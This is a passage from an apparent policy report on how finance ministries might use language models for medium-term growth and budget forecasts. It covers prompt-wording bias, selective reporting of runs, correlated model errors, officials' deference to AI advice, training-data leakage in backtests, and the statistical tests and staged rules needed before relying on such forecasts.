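| January 2021 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 | 12 | 1.5 |
| April 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 | 9 | 2.3 |
| October 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 | 3 | 1.5 |

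By October, nine of the twelve months were already known, and both versions of the request contained them. Over the three months left to forecast, the gap was about as wide as in January, so the new data had not reduced the effect of the short biography. Stevanović, however, takes the smaller gap over the full twelve months as a sign that the young economist learned from the new data.

A third version, with no biography, always gave a forecast between the other two. In their explanations, the experienced economist treated rapid growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation, while the young one dismissed it as noise.

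Both models' training text covered 2021, so the levels of these forecasts are unreliable. Stevanović argues that this knowledge raised both forecasts equally and so does not affect the gap between them. He concedes that mentioning the oil embargo might have led the models to draw on later articles comparing 2021 with the 1970s, in which case the gap is partly hindsight.

The result is compatible with Iadisernia and Camassa's finding that 2,368 invented biographies made no difference to accuracy. They had removed every biography that expressed an opinion, including one of an economist described as optimistic about US growth, and they showed the model the human panel's earlier forecasts. Giving a model a view of how the economy works can change its forecasts a great deal, although a job title seems to have little effect.

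A request can convey such a view even if it includes no biography. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, one favourable sentence, such as one saying that a company's founder had ten years' experience in the industry, raised the estimated chance of success by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered it by 7 to 10. Finance ministries often write similar sentences about their own policies. A request that mentions "an ambitious programme of structural reform" is likely to get a higher growth forecast than one that lists the laws parliament has passed. Staff should describe policies by their content and cost, and settle the wording before anyone sees a forecast. They can also have somebody who doubts the plan write a second version of the request, and publish both forecasts.

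### Choosing among the answers

A model can give different answers to the same request, so staff can choose among its forecasts. Suppose a model's growth forecasts are right on average and normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The highest of five runs is then on average 0.47 points too high, the highest of 20 about 0.75 points, and the highest of 100 about one point. A plan that used the highest of 20 runs for every year would overestimate GDP in the fifth year by nearly 4%, and revenue by about 1.5% of GDP. Averaging that forecast with an official projection that is 0.8 points too high would remove almost none of the official projection's error.

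This can happen without dishonesty. Staff who have worked with the official projection for months may well find the low answers implausible. If they discard the lower half of the runs for that reason, the average of the rest is about 0.3 points too high.

The 0.4 points is an illustration, and the variation can be much smaller. GPT-4o's growth forecasts for the European survey had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05 points, depending on the horizon, so the highest of 20 would have been less than 0.1 points too high. Changing the wording of the prompt can move the forecast much more, as Stevanović's two economists show. A ministry that tries ten wordings and reports one can therefore move the forecast further than a ministry that repeats one wording a hundred times.

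A ministry can't pick a favourable answer if it decides the number of runs in advance and takes the median, as the challenger procedure requires. Outsiders can also check a published forecast by repeating the published request 100 times with the same version of the model. If the ministry's figure is higher than 98 of the answers, somebody probably picked it.

### Errors that many ministries would share

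Finance ministries that use language models will probably choose among the same few, and switching from one to another may not make their forecasts much more varied. Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably learned in training. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts typically reduces the error by only 8% compared with using one model.

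Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from an earlier study. Errors on yes-or-no questions are also bound to be correlated, because everyone is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Two forecasters who both correctly put the chance of an event at 50% would have identical errors. Models and people therefore probably differ less than a comparison of these correlations would imply.

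The correlations also come from different models answering the same question, whereas ministries would ask about different countries. Spiro did not test whether a model that is too optimistic about France is also too optimistic about Italy. If it is, the average error across countries could be much larger. Suppose 20 ministries each typically miss growth by one point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their average typically misses by about 0.5 points. If the correlation is 0.6, it misses by about 0.8. More governments would then discover shortfalls in the same year and have to cut spending or borrow more.

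Human forecasters already err in the same direction, however. Stevanović shows that US inflation averaged 6.93% in 2021, while forecasts made during the year averaged 3.89% for professional economists, 3.83% for Federal Reserve policymakers and 2.65% for the Congressional Budget Office. AI would add to this shared error only if it replaced forecasts that now differ from one another.

Spiro looked for signs that models' errors were spreading to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted, but no more than expected from both approaching the truth. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also more skilled than most users of AI. Their collective Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.084,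 against 0.161 for the best of the three models.

The best protection is to keep at least one forecast from a different method. Stevanović re-estimated a simple statistical model on data from 1973 to 1980, and it forecast 6.19% for 2021, compared with 3.52% when he used all the data since 1960. He chose the 1970s with hindsight, but supply problems and rising commodity prices were already visible in December 2020, and a ministry that had run both versions would at least have seen the risk.

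### How much weight people give to AI forecasts

If officials defer to a model because it is an AI, they may accept a bad forecast they would have questioned from a colleague. Experiments suggest that people treat AI advice much like human advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then gave a final forecast. They gave the recommendation a weight of 0.65 when it came from an enterprise AI system, and 0.55 when it came from a personal AI or a human expert. The uncertainty range for the 0.65 figure is 0.42 to 0.79, so the difference may be due to chance. On average, the final forecasts were more accurate than the initial ones.

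Other studies have found similar results. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people revised their views by similar amounts whether identical advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested whether people would give up a guaranteed reward when a predictor had supposedly foreseen their choice. They gave it up in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% when the predictor was an AI, and 36.6% when it was a human expert.

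A weight of 0.55 to 0.65 would be reasonable for an accurate, independent forecast, but it does little to limit the bias from copying. If a ministry gave the model's forecast a weight of 0.65 and that forecast moved halfway towards the official figure, 0.54 of the 0.8 points of bias would remain, only slightly less than the 0.6 points left with equal weights.

People who trust an AI system may also check its advice less. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), used its explanations more (0.26) and used the evidence less (−0.29). The cause could run the other way, since people who look at the evidence may trust the system less because of what they find. Still, a ministry should give officials the data and the past errors behind a forecast, not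 only the model's written reasoning.

None of these experiments tested finance officials, who have a position to defend. They may accept a model that agrees with the official projection and find fault with one that does not, in which case the model can only add support to the projection. Ministry staff can prevent this by recording their own forecast before they see the model's, then combining the two with weights they set in advance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports this approach. It found that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy more than showing people the AI's advice.

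### When ministers overrule the forecast

A forecast is only advice, and a government can have good reasons to overrule it. A minister may know of a measure that staff left out of the request, and a plan is partly meant to bring about the growth it assumes. Harford makes a similar point, that people often make predictions to shape the future. He also says that much of a forecast's value can come from the work of making it. A ministry that takes its number from a model may therefore miss the discussion in which somebody would have questioned a weak assumption.

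Publishing the gap between the official projection and the challenger forecast leaves the decision with the minister but lets others see it. If the gap is 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, the plan would show that revenue in the fifth year could be lower by about 1.6% of GDP, and the minister would have to give a reason for using the higher figure. After several plans, parliament could compare those reasons with what happened, and could insist on a larger margin if growth had fallen short of the official projection each time.

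Publishing a challenger forecast may not be enough. The private forecasts that euro-area governments ignored were published separately from the plans, and governments did not have to respond to them. A challenger forecast would be harder to ignore if a rule required the plan to include it, under the same policy assumptions and with a written reply from the ministry. No government has yet tested such a rule with a language model.

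The rule would also give ministry staff a reason to keep the gap small. They could let the model find the official figure, describe the reforms favourably, or rerun the request until they got a higher number. An independent fiscal institution should therefore run the model and publish the request and every answer along with the gap.

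## How to validate the forecasts before relying on them

An independent fiscal institution that runs a model beside the official projection still has to decide how far the ministry should rely on it. It can do this in stages, first choosing the benchmarks the model has to beat, then running whatever clean backtests are possible, and finally recording live forecasts for several years without using them in the plan. The first two stages take weeks and mostly rule out bad models. Showing that a model is good takes years, and at the horizon of a medium-term plan it can take decades unless the institution designs the comparison carefully.

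### Choose the benchmarks first

The institution should choose the benchmarks before it sees any of the model's forecasts, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can usually find a benchmark that the model beats.

| Benchmark | How to produce it | What it means if the model does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Official projection | Copy it from the plan, with its policy condition | The model does not improve on the ministry's own work |
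| Consensus forecast | Take the median of a survey of private forecasters that closed at about the same date | A source with a longer record is at least as good |
| Historical average growth | Average the country's past growth, using only figures published by the forecast date | The model has no skill at that horizon |
| Autoregression | Predict growth from its own latest values | The model gains nothing from reading the news |

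For budget figures, the equivalent of the historical average is to assume that the deficit or revenue stays at its last recorded share of GDP, which German planners struggled to beat. Another benchmark is the official projection minus its average past error. If a ministry has overestimated growth four years ahead by 0.6 points on average, this benchmark subtracts 0.6 points from its new four-year-ahead projection. A spreadsheet can do this, so a language model that only removes the ministry's usual optimism adds nothing.

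Simple statistical models are surprisingly hard to beat. Growth and unemployment depend heavily on their own recent values, and a flexible model uses up scarce data learning that. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) describes a common experience among forecasters, whose machine-learning methods use a large set of indicators but forecast less accurately than an autoregression on four past values. Simple relationships can also fail. In the paper's tests, they pointed to a US recession after the interest-rate rises of 2022, but none came.

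A stricter statistical benchmark now takes little computing time. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) trains a small time-series model on artificial data, then adapts it with series simulated from standard econometric models. It estimates the econometric models only on figures published by each forecast date, so the small model's training includes no later outturns or revisions. The small model beat an autoregression in about 80% of the combinations of US series and horizon tested, and updating it takes nine minutes. But it forecasts monthly series, and a plan needs annual growth several years ahead.

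In 2025, IMF economists published a benchmark better suited to a plan. It matches a country's last five years to similar five-year episodes elsewhere since 1950. The match uses six features, including income per person, growth, population growth and capital per unit of output, and allows for one episode unfolding faster than the other. The forecast is the median growth that followed the closest 2% of episodes. The table compares the benchmark's accuracy for Asia-Pacific economies in 2011–2019 with that of forecasts published by the IMF and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a commercial forecaster. All figures are in percentage points, and the typical error is the root mean squared error.

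| Forecaster | Typical error, one year ahead | Typical error, five years ahead | Mean error, one year ahead | Mean error, five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching method | 1.49 | 1.25 | −0.33 | −0.31 |
| IMF | 1.41 | 1.88 | +0.30 | +0.69 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0.80 | 1.39 | +0.11 | +0.51 |

The matching method was the least accurate of the three one year ahead and the most accurate five years ahead. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the economists gave it revised historical data that the other forecasters did not have at the time, and the period contained no world recession. They also scored all three against a smoothed growth trend, although they found similar results with actual growth. Even so, a language model that is less accurate than this method for the later years of a plan is of little use for forecasting those years.

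### Backtest only on what the model cannot know

Most backtests of language models are unreliable because the models have already read about the outcomes. The fake-date tests showed that telling a model to ignore the outcomes doesn't always work. The institution can avoid this problem in two ways.

A validation test can use only outturns from after the model's release, because the model may have seen earlier ones in training. The release date is a safer limit than the developer's published training cutoff, which is approximate. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training text of an open model, OLMo-2, and found that its Federal Reserve documents stopped a year before the stated cutoff. Another model's training text could run past its cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) points out that designers of general forecasting benchmarks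 have already moved to questions that nobody could answer at training time, usually without explaining why.

This test doesn't cover the later years of a plan. By December 2026, a model released in the spring could have been tested against two or three quarters of growth figures per country and some months of inflation figures. Eliseev and Seleznev, who recommend this test, say that too little data has accumulated to judge accuracy with confidence. The test can still expose gross faults, such as a forecast of the wrong measure of inflation or ranges that miss half the actual results.

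Results from just after a model's release also overstate its later accuracy, because its training data is still recent then. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, compared five leading models with the crowd's forecast on questions that resolved only after the models' training cutoffs. Four did better against the crowd on the earlier questions than on the later ones, although their training data could not have included the answers. A ministry should expect accuracy to decline as a model ages, unless staff supply more recent news.

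A popular check for contamination compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Accuracy can drop after the cutoff because the model remembered the earlier answers or because its knowledge is out of date, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate the two. A steady score does not prove that the test was clean either. Even a vague memory of the outcome can make a model look much more accurate. If its growth forecast would otherwise be off by two percentage points, and the memory moves it halfway to the actual figure, the squared error falls by three-quarters, from 4 to 1.

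The institution's other option is a model trained only on text published before a fixed date. Researchers have built several families of these models, with a new version for each year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents versions that start in 1999. *DatedGPT* (2026) covers 2013 to 2024, as do the larger models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026). A researcher can ask the 2013 version about growth in 2018 and score the answer immediately. The versions for 1999 to 2020 would give 22 clean five-year-ahead forecasts for each country. A live test that started in 2027 would not supply as many until the 2050s.

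However, these models are weak. Across seven tests of common-sense reasoning, Kelly and colleagues' largest model answered 58% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, which is about the same size and has no date limit. After extra training, their model followed checkable instructions, such as a word limit, only about 31% of the time. Kelly and colleagues still conclude that eliminating hindsight reduces performance very little. The models a ministry would use are far larger than either theirs or Gemma-3-4B.

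A success with dated models would therefore be stronger evidence than a failure. If one of them forecast growth better than the historical average, memory could not explain it, and a stronger model would probably do at least as well. But a stronger model might still succeed where a dated one failed. An early result, at a much shorter horizon, is discouraging. Arunkumar and colleagues had dated models read the Federal Reserve's statements and minutes, and added the readings to a statistical estimate of US growth in the current quarter. This raised the typical error by 2.6%. Readings from modern models, which had no date limit, improved the estimate by at most 0.9%, and none of the gains was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

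### Run the model beside the official forecast

Parallel running means producing the model's forecasts on the official timetable, publishing them with their dates, and keeping them out of the plan. If the plan used them, ministers might change policy in response and official forecasters might move towards the model, and nobody could later tell which forecaster had been right. In each forecast round, the institution should:

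1. Run the challenger procedure, which gives a median and an 80% range for each year, with the same request as in the previous round.
2. Produce every benchmark on the same day from the same data.
3. Deposit everything with an outside body before the official projection appears, and publish it on budget day.
4. State which published figure will count as the outturn, and which scores it will calculate.

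Zhao and colleagues' live test of US indicators provides a template, though its horizon was much shorter. Their request defined each indicator's unit and whether growth was monthly or annual, and they fixed the weights in their scoring formula before scoring any live result.

Some failures show within a year or two. A model may barely change its forecast when important data arrive, as ChatGPT did with US inflation. It may change its forecast by 0.3 points whenever the ministry changes its own by that amount, which suggests that the model has access to the official figure. Or its forecast for 2031 may jump by a point between rounds although nothing relevant has happened. Any of these is a reason to fix the procedure and start a new record of forecasts.

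### Score the errors

Once the actual figures are available, the institution calculates the mean error and the root mean squared error. It then divides the model's root mean squared error by a benchmark's. A ratio of 0.85 means the model's typical error was 15% smaller than the benchmark's. The eight forecasts below are invented.

| Year | Official error | Model error | Official squared error minus model squared error |
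|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.75 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.25 |
| 5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| 7 | +3.0 | +2.5 | +2.75 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The official projection was too high by 0.75 points on average and the model by 0.38. Their root mean squared errors were 1.44 and 1.22, a ratio of 0.85. The Diebold-Mariano test (1995) checks whether such a lead could be luck. The average difference in the last column is 0.56, and its standard error, which reflects how much the differences vary, is 0.41. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.4. With eight forecasts, the result would have to reach about 2.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a model only as good as the ministry could easily have produced this lead.

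Year 7, a slump, accounts for well over half of the total difference. The institution should therefore repeat the calculation leaving out each year in turn. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared models with and without hindsight, the apparent advantage of hindsight changed sign for several models depending on whether they left out 2020 or 2021.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic, meaning that its standard error allows for differences that are related to one another. In a plan, the differences nearly always are related. For example, a forecast made in 2027 for 2032 and one made in 2028 for 2033 would both miss a crisis that begins in 2030 and lasts four years. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) showed that when the record is short and the forecasts look several periods ahead, the usual correction for this often produces a negative variance,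 which is impossible. They single out a version of the test that Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotic*, designed to keep false alarms at the stated rate even with few forecasts. An institution with ten or twenty outturns should use that version.

### Score the ranges

A finance ministry sets its safety margin from the range around the forecast, so the range needs a separate test. The test is coverage, the share of outturns that fall inside the range. An 80% range should contain about eight outturns in ten, with about one below it and one above.

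A forecaster can do well on coverage just by giving wide ranges, since a range from −20% to +20% would contain every outturn. The quantile score, where lower is better, also penalises width. For the figure that growth has a 10% chance of falling below, the score is 0.1 times the distance to the outturn if the outturn is higher, and 0.9 times the distance if it is lower. For the figure at the top of the range, the weights are reversed. Carriero and colleagues trained their time-series model to minimise this score.

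Suppose a model forecasts growth of 0.5% to 3% and a ministry forecasts −0.5% to 3.5%. If growth turns out to be 1.2%, the model scores 0.1 × 0.7 for the bottom of its range and 0.1 × 1.8 for the top, for a total of 0.25.

| Outturn | Model's range (0.5% to 3%) | Ministry's range (−0.5% to 3.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25 | 0.17 + 0.23 = 0.40 |
| −1.5% | 1.80 + 0.45 = 2.25 | 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40 |

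The narrow range scores better in a normal year and much worse in a slump. If these were the only two outcomes, the ministry's range would score better on average whenever slumps came more often than about once in seven years. A test with no slump in it will therefore favour overconfident models.

Ten independent outturns are too few to detect moderate overconfidence. A range that truly covers 80% of outcomes will contain six or fewer of the ten about 12% of the time, and a range that covers only half will contain seven or more about 17% of the time. Ten are enough to catch a severe fault, such as the one in the Freeciv experiment, where about half the outcomes fell below a figure meant to have 10% below it. With a fault that large, at least four of ten outturns would fall below the range about 83% of the time, compared with about 1% for a correct range. An institution should check the bottom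 of the range first, because a fault this severe shows up after only a few outturns.

### How many forecasts the test needs

Detecting bias takes much longer. The number of independent forecasts needed is (2.8 × σ ÷ b)², where b is the size of the bias, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and 2.8 is the value that gives an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% level. A bias of half a point with a standard deviation of two points requires (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.5)², or about 125 forecasts. With only 50, the test would miss the bias more than half the time.

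A typical error of two points is realistic, since Celasun and colleagues found that typical IMF errors were just below that in advanced economies and just above it in emerging and low-income ones. For developing countries that export fuel, the typical error three to five years ahead was about 3.7 points, which raises the number of forecasts needed to about 430.

Each country provides only one outcome a year for testing forecasts at a given horizon. Pooling countries helps, but only partly, because they share shocks. If the forecast errors of every pair of countries have a correlation of ρ, N countries provide as much evidence each year as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With ρ at 0.3, thirty countries provide as much evidence as about three independent forecasts (30 ÷ 9.7).

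| Countries | Independent forecasts a year | Years needed to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 125 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 46 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 40 |
| 190 | 3.3 | 38 |

Going from ten countries to the whole world shortens the wait by only eight years. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent from one year to the next, and the wait is longer if they aren't. Celasun and colleagues found that in 15–30% of countries outside the advanced group, IMF forecast errors tended to be followed by errors of the same sign, even for forecasts only a year ahead.

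More frequent forecasts help detect differences in accuracy less than one might hope. Arunkumar and colleagues had 150 estimates of US growth, three for each of 50 quarters, and calculated that they could reliably detect differences in typical error only if these were at least 9–13%. Every difference they measured was smaller. An institution that reports "no significant difference" should also publish the smallest difference its test could reliably detect, so that readers don't mistake a weak test for evidence that the forecasts are equally accurate.

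### What shortens the wait

Adding countries works only if the model has the same bias in all of them. A model that is too optimistic about fast-growing economies and too pessimistic about ageing ones could pass a pooled test and still give biased forecasts for both. The institution should therefore also report results for groups of similar countries, even though each group's result will be less certain.

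One- and two-year forecasts can be checked sooner. If parallel running starts in 2027, statisticians will publish the outturn for a one-year forecast in early 2029 and for a five-year forecast in early 2033. Using early results to judge longer forecasts assumes that the ranking of forecasters stays the same at longer horizons, and the matching method shows that it may not. Early results can reveal careless errors or overconfidence in a model, but they are weak evidence for trusting its fifth-year figure.

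Comparing two forecasts of the same outturn reduces the data needed for validation the most. If the ministry expects 2.5% growth and the model expects 2%, a recession raises both errors by the same amount. The errors differ by half a point whatever the outturn, which determines only which forecast was nearer.

This doesn't help much if the model is always half a point below the ministry in every country, since a run of bad years would make the lower forecast look right by luck. If the model is correct on average, the Diebold-Mariano test would need about 500 independent forecasts, four times as many as the test for bias, because the gain in squared error averages only 0.25, with a standard deviation of 2 from year to year. Scoring the two forecasters on different outturns would take more than 8,000.

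The comparison has more statistical power when the gap between the model's forecast and the ministry's varies between countries. Suppose the model forecasts growth half a point lower than Italy's ministry does and half a point higher than Poland's does. A world recession lowers growth in both countries, so on balance it favours neither forecaster. If the model is right about both countries, the Italian ministry's error (forecast minus outcome) will on average be one point higher than the Polish ministry's.

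With a correlation of 0.3 between countries' errors, shocks that hit one country alone account for 70% of the variance in errors, or 2.8 out of 4. If the gaps between the model's forecasts and the ministries' have a standard deviation of half a point across countries, about 90 forecasts are enough to show that the gaps help predict the ministries' errors. Thirty countries supply that many in about three years. If only half of each gap proves justified, the test needs about twelve years. Even a small institution can afford this test, because running its model on other countries' published plans costs little.

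The calculation assumes that, apart from one worldwide shock, countries' errors are unrelated. Neighbouring countries also share regional shocks, such as the rise in European energy prices in 2022, so the wait will be somewhat longer than calculated. The test also shows only whether the model ranks the official projections correctly from most to least optimistic, not whether all of them are too high. The institution already has better evidence on that in the ministries' own past errors, which go back decades in some countries and can't be contaminated by what a model remembers.

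### When the model, the data or the policy changes

A forecasting record applies only to the model version, prompt and tools that produced it. Eliseev and Seleznev noted in March 2026 that the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, rarely included a model more than two months old. A ministry that always uses the newest model will therefore never have a record for it at the horizons that matter to the plan.

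Keeping the old version preserves the record, but the model's knowledge goes out of date, and a company can withdraw a model it hosts. One compromise is for the institution to keep an unchanged copy of a model whose weights anyone can download and run it alongside the newest commercial model. When the institution replaces the commercial model, it runs the old and new versions together for at least one full year of forecast rounds and starts a separate record for the new one.

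Joining the two versions' records assumes that both are equally accurate relative to the benchmark. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that when the difference in accuracy varies over time, the standard Diebold-Mariano test almost never finds a false difference but can miss real ones. A joined record may therefore show no advantage over the benchmark even if the new version is good, because the old one was poor.

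Data revisions affect both the data used to make the forecasts and the outcomes used to score them. According to research that Carriero and colleagues cite, first estimates of quarterly US growth are later revised by more than one percentage point on average, measured at an annual rate. The institution should save the data as they stood on the forecast date and build every benchmark from them, since a historical average calculated from revised figures uses information that nobody had at the time. For the outcome, it can follow the IMF researchers and use the figure published the following autumn. Scoring the forecasts again against the latest figures is also worthwhile. If the model beats the benchmark on one set of figures and loses to it on the other, the result is a tie.

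Later policy changes can reverse which borrowing forecast looks more accurate. In March 2023, the Office for Budget Responsibility forecast that the UK would borrow £85 billion in 2024–25 if policy did not change. The UK borrowed £152 billion, of which £53 billion came from policy changes made after the forecast. A model that ignored the unchanged-policy assumption and forecast £150 billion would look almost perfect. But borrowing without the policy changes was about £99 billion, so the model's forecast would be £51 billion too high and the official forecast £14 billion too low.

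The institution should score borrowing forecasts against both the raw outturn and the outturn adjusted for policy changes. It should ask the model for two forecasts, one under current policy and one that allows for what ministers are likely to do. It should compare the first with the official projection. The second may be more useful to a lender, and can be scored against the raw outturn. Growth needs less adjustment than borrowing, so the growth results are the safer guide when the two disagree.

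### A rule for reliance

The evidence a ministry needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If a comment from the model is wrong, staff lose an hour. If a published challenger forecast is wrong, the ministry has to write an unnecessary reply. If the central forecast is wrong, the government may commit money it will not have. The ministry can therefore expand a model's role in three steps, from commenting on forecasts to producing a challenger forecast and then the central forecast, with a separate decision for each variable and horizon.

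| Level | How the ministry uses the model | What the model needs first | What moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | Staff read its objections to the plan's assumptions, and its forecasts stay in the public archive | A fixed request, saved data, and a copying test that shows little pull from the official figure | Invented quotations or data |
| Published challenger | The plan prints its forecast beside the official one, and the ministry replies in writing | About three years of parallel running, no clear loss to the official projection or the historical average one and two years ahead, and outturns below its range about as rarely as it stated | A clear loss to the historical average, or a new version without a year of overlap |
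| Input to the central forecast | The ministry gives it a weight that it set in advance | A clear win over the best benchmark at the same horizon, across many countries, in a record that includes a recession and survives leaving out any single year | Failure of any of these tests, or a new version without its own record |

The test a model must pass before parliament uses its forecasts to question the ministry's is deliberately easy. Three years of data are almost never enough to show that a model is better than the ministry, and the model only has to be good enough that the ministry should explain a large gap between their forecasts. A parliament that does not want to wait three years can ask the ministry to respond to the consensus forecast in the meantime.

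The test for the central forecast is strict because the gain from adding the model is small. If the model and the ministry are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible when the same shocks cause errors in both forecasts, averaging them cuts the typical error by only about 5%. A ministry can get part of that gain by adding the consensus forecast, which already has a track record. Even a model that passes the test should start with a modest weight, such as a quarter, to limit the effect of any undetected fault on the plan.

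If testing begins in 2027, a model could become a published challenger around 2031. It could contribute to the fifth year of a central forecast in 2035 at the earliest, when the outturns for its first three five-year forecasts will be available. It would also qualify only if the institution has kept the same version running and the period has included a recession. Until then, the ministry can correct the later years of its own projection by subtracting its average past error.
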